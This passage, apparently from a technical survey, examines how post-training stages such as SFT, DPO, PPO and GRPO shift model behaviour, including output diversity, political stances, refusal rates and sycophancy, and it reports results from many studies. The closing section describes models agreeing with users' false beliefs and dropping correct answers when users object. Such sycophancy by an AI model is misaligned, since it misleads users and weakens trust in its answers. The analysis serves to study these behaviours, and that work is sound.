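In a real network, training on one response also changes the probabilities of others. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. The probabilities of unrelated responses hardly changed, but a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely. When they trained on many pairs, these effects interfered with each other, and many of the chosen responses became less likely.

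Another problem arises when the labels always agree, because $p$ is then 1 and the formula from the label-shuffling example, $\Delta = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, has no finite value. DPO can keep lowering its loss by increasing $\Delta$, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how large $\Delta$ becomes.

Training for the same number of steps doesn't bring the methods to comparable points either. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Preference Optimization Doing, How and Why?*, compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement-learning algorithm in many RLHF systems. At regular intervals they measured whether a further training step would make the finished model's responses more likely. DPO's steps consistently did. PPO's steps were mostly neutral, with a slight tendency to make those responses less likely, because the model was still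 trying out different responses. Stopping both after 1,000 steps could therefore interrupt them at very different stages.

Online DPO is a useful intermediate between ordinary DPO and RLHF. The model writes new responses in each round, a reward model or a person labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. If online DPO behaves like RLHF and ordinary DPO doesn't, the source of the responses is a more likely explanation for the difference than the loss function. Xiong and colleagues found that their iterative version outperformed ordinary DPO, although the new labels also gave it more information.

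### Rejection sampling against DPO and RLHF

*RS-DPO* (Khaki, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested several of these methods on one Llama 2 7B model after SFT. For each prompt, the model wrote 16 responses and a reward model scored them. One arm used DPO on the best and worst of the 16, and another used DPO on the pairs that came with the dataset. With the same number of pairs, DPO on the model's own responses scored higher on two tests judged by GPT-4.

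The reward model had been trained on several other datasets, so better labels could explain this result. The advantage remained when Khaki and colleagues used a reward model trained only on the original pairs, which makes the source of the responses a more likely explanation. However, the two arms still differed in both the responses and the labels.

Rejection sampling used the same best responses as the best-and-worst arm but did worse. Two possible reasons are that it lacked the information in the rejected responses and that it used SFT instead of DPO. The comparison with PPO is weaker because PPO ran with a learning rate 20 times as high as DPO's and with reduced numerical precision.

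*Is it RL or Data?* compares rejection sampling with reinforcement learning under tighter controls. Chaudhry (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on counting problems with whole-number answers, which a program checked. One arm used GRPO and the other used rejection sampling, which here meant SFT on every correct response instead of only the best one. Chaudhry ran each method on three sets of prompts, with three seeds per set. For the easy and mixed-difficulty sets, both methods had 19,200 sampled responses. The third set contained only the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts that the starting model solved on some attempts but not all.

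Chaudhry deliberately favored rejection sampling when choosing the training settings, trying nine combinations for each prompt set, or 27 runs in all. GRPO used a recipe from earlier work without any search. The starting model solved 67.3% of the test problems.

| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| Mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
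| Sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |

On the easy prompts, rejection sampling trained on 47.2 million tokens and GRPO on only 12.4 million, so the amount of training does not explain GRPO's lead. Responses that hit the length limit were counted as wrong, and GRPO's hit it more often, so correcting for this would probably widen the gap. Even if every cut-off response from rejection sampling had been right and every one from GRPO wrong, GRPO would still have led by 6.0 to 7.8 points.

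Chaudhry also tested whether the reward had to measure correctness. With the mixed prompts and one seed, GRPO reached 78.7% with the correctness reward, 63.7% with a reward for stating any explicit answer, and 47.7% with a random reward. GRPO alone was therefore not enough to produce the gain.

Most of the gain was on hard problems. Rejection sampling had few hard examples to train on, since only 595 of the 7,961 correct responses in its mixed set came from hard prompts. The starting model could already solve 98 of 100 sampled test problems at least once in 64 attempts, and GRPO did not raise that number. GRPO mainly made rare successes more frequent. A developer should therefore check whether the starting model occasionally produces mockery before concluding that reinforcement learning created it.

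To find out how much the age of the responses matters, Chaudhry ran rejection sampling in three rounds, with new responses from the updated model in the second and third. This closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap, about 30%. GRPO's use of failed responses does not explain all of the other 70%, because GRPO sampled from the updated model 300 times, compared with twice in the three-round run. Chaudhry cites two earlier studies in which SFT on selected responses from the current model came close to GRPO. Rejection sampling with new responses at every step could help separate the effect of newer responses from the effect of using failed ones.

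The same approach could separate the effects of each part of a training method on mockery. All five arms below start from the same checkpoint and use the same prompts, and one reward model provides all labels and scores.

| Arm | Training responses | Main change from the arm above |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on existing pairs | Written by other models | (First arm) |
| DPO on the model's best and worst responses | Written once by the starting model | Source of the responses |
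| SFT on those best responses | The same best responses | No rejected responses, and a different loss |
| Repeated SFT on the best responses | New ones in every round | Newer responses |
| RLHF | New ones at every step | Scores for all responses, and still newer responses |

Two of the steps still change more than one thing. Also running SFT on the first arm's chosen responses would help show whether removing the contrast has the same effect when another model wrote the text.

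### Data, method, reward model and prompts in 2024

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2 13B, a tuned version of Llama 2, and changed four parts of preference training in turn. They averaged results from 11 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. The model averaged 56.8 after SFT.

| What changed | What stayed fixed | Effect on the average |
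|---|---|---|
| Preference dataset, 14 in all | DPO | Scores from 51.5 to 61.0 |
| PPO in place of DPO | Each of five datasets | +0.1 to +1.2, with a mean of +0.7 |
| 70B reward model in place of 13B | PPO and the UltraFeedback dataset | +0.6 |
| More math and coding prompts for PPO | Each of four reward models | −0.3 to −0.7 |

Ivison and colleagues concluded that the quality of the preference data matters most, followed by the training method, the reward model and the prompts. But the datasets differ in many ways at once, including their topics, labels, size (from about 7,000 to 500,000 pairs) and the models or people that wrote the responses. The range across 14 datasets will also tend to be larger than the difference between two methods. The ranking is useful for choosing among those options, but it doesn't show that data generally have a larger effect than methods.

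DPO and PPO used the same labeled pairs, and PPO's prompts came from the same dataset. But PPO also trained on new responses from the model, as the paper notes, so its 0.7-point advantage over DPO is an effect of the complete procedure, including those responses.

That average also hides how much PPO's effect depended on the preference data. PPO's mean advantage in safety was 2.3 points, but almost all of it came from one dataset of human votes, Chatbot Arena 2023, where the safety score was 67.3 after DPO and 79.4 after PPO. With each of the other four datasets, the two methods' safety scores were within a point of each other. Truthfulness was 8.0 points lower with PPO than with DPO after training on Nectar, and 2.2 points higher after training on UltraFeedback.

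The reward model's effect seems to depend on how the developer uses it. When it was used only to pick the best of 16 responses from the SFT model, the 13B version raised the average score by 5.8 points and the 70B version by 10.3. After PPO, the larger reward model improved the average by only 0.6 points over the smaller one. These averages cover different sets of tests, so they are not directly comparable, but the contrast is large. Most of the gain after PPO was in grade-school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. PPO with a 70B reward model reached 62% when the prompts came from that test's training set.

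### Eight methods at four sizes

Li's 2026 comparison, the one with the seed error described earlier, covered eight methods and four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct. The table gives accuracy on grade-school math problems under the strict format rule for the six methods that trained without severe problems. Like SimPO, IPO and KTO are variants of DPO. A dash marks a missing result.

| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
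|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| SFT | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 34.5% | 52.2% | – | 81.4% |
| KTO | 33.8% | 51.2% | 15.3% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. SFT did best at 3B and worst at 7B. A method chosen from tests on a small model could therefore be a poor choice for a larger one.

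Model size changed together with how the weights were trained. The models up to 3B had all their weights trained, while the 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. To separate the two effects, Li planned a two-by-two test with 3B and 7B models under both kinds of training. At 3B, LoRA made little difference: SFT scored 18.0% with it and 18.4% without, and SimPO scored 6.9% both ways. But Li lacked the resources for full training at 7B, so that combination went untested, and the experiment can't rule out that LoRA affects the ranking at 7B. Li attributes the reversal to size, which is plausible but remains an assumption.

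Answer format explains much of the reversal. At 7B, SimPO's score was 4.9 points higher under the strict rule than under the flexible one, while SFT's was 3.9 points lower. Under the flexible rule, SimPO would therefore score about 80.9% and SFT about 80.3%. SimPO's lead would shrink from 9.4 points to 0.6, so the methods seem to have differed mainly in how the model presented its answers.

The comparison of SFT with the preference methods also varies the data. SFT used the reference solutions that come with the problems, while the preference methods used pairs of responses the model had written. The difference in results between SFT and DPO therefore reflects both the method and the training responses.

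None of the 19 DPO variants that Li tested at 1.5B significantly beat original DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Li concludes that changes to the loss are worth only about 1 point. This fits many of the variants, but average scores ranged from 38.2% to 53.9%, so a poor choice of loss can lower performance by much more.

Settings may explain some of the poor results. Li used a $\beta$ of 0.1 for both DPO and SimPO, but $\beta$ has a different role in the two losses because SimPO divides each log-probability by the length of the response. Another experiment, described below, used 2.0 for SimPO, as the method's developers recommended. Li's result therefore applies to SimPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1.

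*Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) reports small preliminary tests outside mathematics, on writing product reviews in a particular user's style. Four DPO variants did not consistently beat the original DPO. The scores measured overlap with the user's real reviews, which is at least closer to measuring how a model writes than a math score is.

Li's tests on other tasks suggest that a ranking may carry over very little. At 1.5B, the best and worst of five methods differed by 19.3 points on the problems the models had trained for, but by only 0.5 on harder competition mathematics. They also differed by 0.5 points on three general reasoning tests, where every tuned model stayed within 0.3 points of the starting checkpoint. Li did not measure flattery, refusals or tone, so the rankings are not direct evidence of which method makes a model more mocking.

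### Three methods on the same opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured models' stances, which are closer to character, on subjects such as immigration, abortion and climate change. They asked 550 questions on 11 topics and sampled five responses to each question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that a response supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. In a sample of 100 responses, two of the researchers agreed with its classifications 92% of the time.

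They first ran SFT on base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families with one of two datasets. WildChat contains real conversations with a chatbot, and 72% of its relevant examples were neutral, often because the chatbot refused to take a position. Alpaca contains instructions and answers written by a model, and 67% of its relevant examples were supportive. After SFT on WildChat, the 3B Llama model's probability of giving a neutral response about immigration rose by 0.38, mostly during the first tenth of training. After SFT on Alpaca, that probability rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive response rose by 0.15. Both runs used the same method and base model, so the difference came from the SFT data.

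Next, Bhatia and colleagues trained the models with PPO, DPO or SimPO on two common preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They report that the models' stances mostly stayed as they were after SFT. Some changes were sizable, however. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of support by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, more than SFT on Alpaca had changed the same model's support for immigration.

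They attribute the generally small changes to the datasets, where the chosen and rejected responses usually express similar stances, so the labels do little to favor one side. The pairs differ more in length, tone and writing style. This is an important limit on the conclusion that SFT sets a model's values. A developer worried about mockery wants to measure tone, and pairs that hardly affect opinions on immigration could still have a large effect on tone.

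To test the explanation, they made 9,453 pairs of responses with a clear difference in stance. Qwen2.5-72B answered every prompt twice, once in support of a position and once against it. One version of the dataset always labeled the supporting response as chosen, and the other reversed the labels. They then used each of the three methods to train on the same pairs. The table shows the change in the probability of the chosen stance on immigration in the 3B Llama model.

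| SFT data | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| WildChat | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Alpaca | Support | +0.07 | +0.28 | +0.06 |
| Alpaca | Oppose | +0.37 | +0.26 | −0.02 |

DPO changed the WildChat model's stances a lot, while PPO hardly changed them. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's small effect to the KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting checkpoint. In a separate test, weakening the penalty allowed larger changes. But PPO had a large effect on the Alpaca model when the chosen responses opposed the position, moving it further toward opposition than DPO did on 8 of the 11 topics. Whether PPO preserves stances therefore depends on the SFT data and on which side the labels favor. Similarly, the weaker amplification that Liu and colleagues found under GRPO depended on the order of the stages.

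The paper also reports results for a second model, Qwen3 4B. For models that began with Alpaca, the changes listed for Qwen3 4B match those for Llama to two decimal places on every topic. This is almost certainly a copying error, so these results can't show whether the large PPO effect extends beyond Llama.

The learning rate is a serious confounder. DPO used $10^{-5}$, while PPO and SimPO used $5\times10^{-7}$, one-twentieth as much. In these pairs the labels always favor the same stance, so the DPO loss has no finite optimum and the learning rate helps determine how far the model moves. Bhatia and colleagues varied the KL penalty, DPO's $\beta$ and SimPO's target margin, but did not report a test with equal learning rates.

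Their results for $\beta$ also suggest that DPO stopped well short of its ideal solution. In theory, a smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from the reference, but they found that it moved less. A smaller $\beta$ also weakens DPO's first updates, so the model would be expected to move less if training ended early. Running all three methods at several learning rates and comparing the stances of models at the same measured KL divergence would show how much of the difference between DPO and PPO remains.

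## Reading the checkpoints released after each training stage

Experiments like these take more computing power than most researchers have, but testing models that somebody else has trained takes much less. To find out when Tülu 3 or OLMo 3 developed a behavior, a researcher can download the checkpoints from before and after each stage, send them the same questions and compare how often the behavior appears. If a model mocks users in 10% of responses after SFT and 25% after DPO, the DPO stage raised mockery by 15 percentage points.

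That statement is correct as long as "the DPO stage" means everything that happened between the two checkpoints. In the notation used earlier, a stage turns the model $M_{k-1}$ into $M_k = T(M_{k-1}, d_k, m_k)$, and the comparison measures

$$Y(M_k) - Y(M_{k-1}).$$

The difference in behavior between the checkpoints before and after stage $k$ is the effect of training the model that entered the stage on the data $d_k$ with the method $m_k$, at a certain learning rate and for a certain number of steps, compared with no further training. Testing whether DPO itself makes models more mocking requires also training the same starting checkpoint on the same data with another method.

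The name of a stage gives very little information about the data used or the length of training. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) lists the stages of many public checkpoint series, and "SFT" means training on outputs from QwQ in one, GLM-4.6 in another and Mixtral in a third. Sky-T1 7B went through SFT, reinforcement learning, SFT on a different dataset and reinforcement learning again, so this one model has two SFT effects to measure. The length of a stage also matters. Ai2 continued the reinforcement learning of OLMo 3 Think 32B to make version 3.1, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which scores how well models' explanations help to predict their behavior, found the highest score in that line after the extra training.

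The model released as the "before" checkpoint may also not be the one the training stage started from. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) retrained OLMo 2 1B, compared its settings with Ai2's logs, and found that Ai2's SFT run had started from a checkpoint that is not public. Subtracting the public base model's score from the SFT model's may therefore not measure exactly the effect of the SFT stage. The logged run also summed the loss over tokens, while the retraining averaged it, and this setting can change how much long responses count.

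### Thirteen checkpoints of OLMo 3

Post-trained models tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly, and researchers have attributed this loss of diversity to different training methods. *Mind the Gap* (2025) used OLMo checkpoints to study story writing, and later work cites it for finding the steepest drop in diversity at DPO. Other researchers attributed the loss to SFT or the reward stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) looked for the drop in 13 OLMo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion weights each: the base model, three from the Think line, three from the Instruct line and six RL-Zero models.

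Each model wrote 16 responses to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and questions about values. The researchers removed any written reasoning first, so the scores describe only the final answers. They used four measures:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| EAD | Variety of wording: the number of distinct word sequences, corrected for length |
| SBERT distance | Variety of meaning: 0 if all responses have the same embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning) |
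| Vendi score | The effective number of different responses, from 1 to 16, calculated from the same embeddings |
| NLI diversity | Whether responses imply or contradict one another, with values above 1 meaning more contradiction than agreement |

For $K$ responses with embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_K$, the SBERT distance is

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

The next table gives the average change in this distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value.

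| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 effective responses in the base model to 1.8 in the finished models. This does not independently confirm the drop in SBERT distance, because both measures use the same embeddings. EAD, which measures variety in wording, often rose instead. On story prompts, the Think line's EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its SBERT distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who counted only distinct phrases would have concluded that training made the stories more varied.

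Two models can also become more similar on one measure while becoming less similar on another. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3 after each training stage in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. The average distance in meaning between the two models' responses fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. Over the same stages, the models grew further apart in their use of headers and of stock openings and closings.

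Some of the lost diversity was variation among wrong answers. The base model solved only about half of a set of grade-school math problems, and wrong answers can differ in many ways, so a model that stops making errors will look less diverse even if it can produce as many correct solutions as before. When Karouzos and colleagues kept only the correct responses, 83% of the drop in diversity remained for following formatting instructions and 57% to 64% for mathematics, but less than 10% for HumanEval, a set of coding problems.

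### The same method with opposite effects

The −38 in the Instruct row is the SFT model's percentage change in diversity from the base model. But Instruct SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity. The Instruct SFT stage therefore raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base value, with increases on 13 of the 15 tasks. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the SBERT distance rose from 0.119 to 0.327, close to the base model's 0.353.

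SFT removed 62 points of diversity in one stage and added 24 in another. DPO removed 4 points from Think and 23 from Instruct. Reinforcement learning slightly raised diversity in Think and lowered it in Instruct. So neither "SFT reduces diversity" nor "DPO reduces diversity" can be a general explanation, although either may be true of a particular model.

Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO reduced Think's diversity only slightly because little was left to remove. This explains only part of the difference between Think and Instruct, because DPO also removed a smaller share of the remaining diversity from Think (about 11%) than from Instruct (about 37%).

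The researchers attribute this mainly to the data. Only two teacher models wrote the responses for Think SFT, while the Instruct data came from a wider range of sources, including several GPT models. Imitating two related teachers would plausibly narrow a model more than imitating many. But the comparison can't establish this, because nobody trained the base model directly on the Instruct data. Doing so might have preserved even more diversity. The researchers acknowledge that a second round of SFT on almost any new data might have broadened a model that Think SFT had narrowed.

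The Instruct and Think lines also differ in more than the number of teachers. The Instruct examples leave out written reasoning and include calls to software functions. Instruct's DPO stage used about 260,000 pairs, including multi-turn conversations and pairs labeled by a GPT judge, compared with 200,000 for Think. Each checkpoint also comes from only one training run. A direct test would run SFT on several copies of the base model with the same prompts and number of examples, and vary only whether one, two or ten teachers wrote the responses.

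RL-Zero's 93% needs similar care, because these models also improved much less than Think. They solved 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. They may have stayed diverse partly because training changed them so little. Measuring their KL divergence from the base model would help check this.

### Turning off the written reasoning

Writing out reasoning before answering might itself make Think's answers less varied. Karouzos and colleagues tested this without changing the weights, by giving the three Think checkpoints an empty reasoning section so that they answered immediately. If the answers became as varied as the base model's, the reasoning format would be making them less varied.

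The paper reports that diversity did not recover on any task, but its own detailed results show a large recovery in summarization:

| Task | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 |
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 |
| One-sentence news summaries | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 |
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.172 | 0.051 | 0.052 |
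| Questions about values | 0.408 | 0.091 | 0.102 |

For the Reddit posts, turning off the reasoning recovered 84% of the lost diversity. Summary quality fell sharply, at least for the CNN and Daily Mail articles, so some of the recovered diversity may consist of bad summaries. On the 12 tasks outside summarization, the SBERT distance changed by at most 0.057, and sometimes it fell. The models had not been trained to answer with an empty reasoning section, so any change is harder to interpret.

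The test is good evidence that, outside summarization, the narrow answers come from the weights and don't depend on the model writing out its reasoning. It doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

Without its reasoning, Think solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, the same as the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, so its greater diversity is not just a result of making more mistakes. However, Think was not answering in its usual way, while the RL-Zero model was.

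### How much was already in the base model

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that SFT mostly reveals a narrowness that pretraining created. They sampled Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, at two sizes each, 50 times on each of 100 open-ended questions. The responses were already very similar after SFT, and DPO and RLVR made them only modestly more similar. Nearly the same questions had the most uniform answers after every stage.

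To study the model before any tuning, they asked the Llama 3.1 8B base model to complete metaphors. A plain prompt produced varied images for time, including a worm and a rubber band. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the same prompt, 87 of 100 completions compared time to a river. This opening made the untuned model answer like a tuned one, so the apparent effect of the first SFT stage depends on the prompt given to the base model.

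They also ran SFT on this base model with about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of them about the five topics in the test. The tuned model still had a favorite image for four of the five. They then added one metaphor per topic. When that metaphor used the model's existing favorite image, the image rose to between 48% and 92% of responses. A single implausible example, such as time as a sandwich, had no such effect.

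Fortier and colleagues conclude that SFT can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their follow-up contradicts the second claim, because the model learned an implausible metaphor for time from five to seven copies, less than 1% of the training set. A better summary is that SFT needs fewer examples to strengthen a tendency the base model already has than to create a new one.

### SFT at 7B, DPO at 13B

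Even within one model family, the training stage with the largest effect can change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) measured OLMo 2's branching factor on a story-writing task. The branching factor is roughly the number of tokens the model is effectively choosing among at each step, calculated as $e^{\bar H}$, where $\bar H$ is the average entropy (uncertainty) per token. A branching factor of 1 means that the model assigns all the probability to a single token at every step.

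| Model | Reduction at SFT | Reduction at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

The main cause appears to be SFT if we study only the 7B model, but DPO if we study only the 13B model. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) used a different measure on OLMo 2 7B and found a significant drop at each of SFT, DPO and RLVR. This finding supports the direction of the changes at 7B, but the paper has no 13B results to check the reversal.

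Size may not be the reason for the reversal. Both models used the same SFT mixture of 939,344 prompts, according to *OLMo-Detect*, so a difference in SFT data can't explain why SFT narrowed the 7B model so much more. The base models and the training settings remain possible causes. The DPO data did differ, because Ai2 sampled on-policy responses from early SFT versions at both sizes and built a separate dataset for each, according to its report on the models, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The two DPO runs therefore differ in model size, the model DPO started from and the preference pairs. The DPO comparison also rests on one task and one trained model per size.

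Other behaviors are also hard to predict from the name of a training stage. Murray and colleagues found that DPO and RLVR strengthened some of Tülu 3's quirks and weakened others, and the same difficulty arises in studies of sycophancy that use public checkpoints.

Checkpoints that branch from the same model are more informative than a single chain of training stages. Yang also tested a public series in which SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. From there, DPO lowered it to 2.17 and PPO, in a separate branch, to 2.19. The shared starting point removes one major difference between the two methods. Iterative DPO, which collects preferences on the model's newer responses, narrowed the model less, and Yang suggests that the newer responses are the reason. But PPO also trains on new responses from the model and narrowed it about as much as ordinary DPO did, so newer responses can't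 be the whole explanation.

### Models that match and then diverge

All these comparisons raise the question of when two models count as the same starting point. Developers usually check the models' scores. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) tested whether checking scores is enough.

Six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had trained on 49 billion tokens each trained on another 500 million, about 1% more, from a different source: web text, web text with another filter, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematics or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of those drafts. All six then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples and the same DPO on 60,000 preference pairs, with three seeds.

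After SFT, the web and safety copies were within about two points of each other on refusals, general ability and instruction following. The web copy refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety copy 88.2%. DPO then made both refuse less often because its preference data favored helpful answers. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests.

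| Test set | Web text last | Safety text last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The safety copy began slightly lower than the other copy and ended about 7 points higher, at roughly 64% compared with 57%. DPO changed the weights of both copies by nearly the same amount in the one seed the researchers checked, so the difference did not arise simply because DPO changed the safety copy less.

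The result held for GRPO as well as DPO. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to teach both copies to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, with a reward that did not depend on refusals. The copies learned the task about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy, but the refusal rate fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

The order of the training text also mattered. Two more copies of the model trained on the same safety text and filtered web text, but in opposite orders. DPO lowered refusals by an average of 21 points in the copy that trained on the safety text last, and by 36 points in the copy that trained on it first. The total amount of safety text therefore can't explain the difference.

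The experiment gives limited evidence about safety text in particular, because the copy trained on synthetic educational text ended with a refusal rate not significantly different from the safety copy's. The safety copy also refused harmless requests more often, so a general readiness to refuse is what survived.

The effect also shrank when the last 500 million tokens made up a smaller share of the training. The safety copy's advantage was 9.1 points at the 49-billion-token checkpoint (before test prompts that overlapped with the safety text were removed), 3.0 points at 504 billion tokens, with a lot of variation between seeds, and about 0.5 at 4 trillion. This doesn't show that full-size models avoid the problem, because their final phases are larger too. OLMo 3's last pretraining phase of 50 billion tokens is about 0.8% of what came before it, close to the 1% at the experiment's 49-billion-token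 checkpoint. Whether a mixed phase of that size has a comparable effect in a larger model is untested.

Equal scores before a stage therefore do not make two models equal starting points. In symbols, $Y(M) = Y(M')$ does not imply

$$Y\big(T(M,d,m)\big) = Y\big(T(M',d,m)\big).$$

Suppose two SFT models both mock users in 10% of responses, and a developer trains one with DPO and the other with RLHF on the same preference pairs. If the rates end at 15% and 30%, the developer can't attribute the 15-point difference to the methods, because the models might have diverged even under identical training. Starting both methods from copies of one checkpoint rules out that explanation. A developer who cares about both checkpoints can run each method from each one. This takes four runs instead of two, but it also shows whether the better method depends on the starting checkpoint.

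## Why studies of sycophancy name different causes

Two groups tested the same OLMo 3 checkpoints for sycophancy and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) found that the model was almost as sycophantic after SFT as after preference tuning, and argued that preference tuning is probably not the main cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that DPO more than doubled the rate of sycophancy. Both results can be right, because the two groups measured different behaviors and only Blank and colleagues changed the training data.

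### The older explanation

For several years, the usual explanation was that people like agreement and RLHF trains models to agree more. Perez and colleagues (2022) gave models short invented biographies in which a user stated an opinion and then asked for the model's view. Dialogue models tended to repeat the user's opinion. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants and looked for its source in human preference data. Responses that matched the user's views were more likely to be preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

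Sharma and colleagues concluded only that human judgments were likely part of the cause. Yang and colleagues point out that later papers often repeated this explanation without testing earlier training stages. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reports that early measurements had also found sycophancy in pretrained models, which already gave some reason to doubt the explanation.

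Shapira and colleagues worked out when the older explanation would hold. In their formula for the ideal RLHF solution, given earlier, $w_{\text{agree}}$ and $w_{\text{correct}}$ are the averages of $\exp(r/\beta)$ over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses. On a prompt that conveys a false belief, agreement becomes more common exactly when $w_{\text{agree}}$ is larger than $w_{\text{correct}}$. If training moves the model only slightly, this happens when agreeing responses have the higher average reward. Under stronger training, a few agreeing responses with very high rewards can make $w_{\text{agree}}$ larger even when agreeing responses have the lower average reward.

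In the theory, this reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one. Its sign depends on the average log-odds that labelers prefer the agreeing response, which can be negative even when they prefer it in most comparisons. Suppose a model has ten equally likely agreeing responses, and labelers compare each with the same correction. They prefer nine of the ten 60% of the time, and the last, which is grotesque flattery, 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, but the average log-odds are about −0.09, so light training would make agreement rarer.

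Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added pressure from a user, who either suggests a wrong answer or disputes the model's first one. They then generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each prompt and scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, so the condition for amplification is common, but most prompts in this test did not meet it.

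### What each study counted

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, or going along with what users claim, want or think of themselves when a good response would correct them, add a caveat or push back. Other tests of sycophancy don't always require the user to be wrong.

| Test | What counts as sycophancy | Must the user be wrong? |
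|---|---|---|
| Shapira and colleagues | Endorsing a false belief that the prompt conveys | Yes |
| Blank and colleagues | Dropping a correct answer after the user objects | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, factual questions | Changing a right answer to a wrong one after a rebuttal | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues, opinions | Siding with the view in the user's biography | No |
| Yang and colleagues, advice | Validating the user, avoiding direct guidance or accepting the user's assumptions | No |
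| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Failing to challenge a claim that calls for a challenge | The claim must be wrong, unsupported or otherwise in need of challenge |

The opinion test, which Yang and colleagues took from Perez, is especially hard to interpret in base models. In one item, a researcher named Mark introduces himself, says that interpretability research is important, and asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. The text ends with "Answer:". Because a base model has learned to continue text, it may simply write what Mark would say. All three base models in the study sided with the user in about 72% of their scored answers, but this is not necessarily flattery.

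Yao and colleagues distinguished deference to a claim in the prompt from capitulation, in which a model drops its answer because the user objects. Across 13 checkpoints from five model lines, they found deference in every base model. Capitulation was largely absent from base models but present in every tuned checkpoint. Studies that mostly measure deference will therefore tend to trace sycophancy to pretraining, while those that measure capitulation will trace it to later stages.

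The factual test in *Don't Blame The Preferences* places half of its rebuttals after the model's answer and the other half before the question, as a note giving a particular answer. The published score pools both kinds.

### The 92 percent figure

Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 Instruct 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B, a small Hugging Face model that also has public checkpoints. Preference tuning used DPO for the first two models and its variant APO for SmolLM3. All scores below are percentages.

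| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference tuning | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
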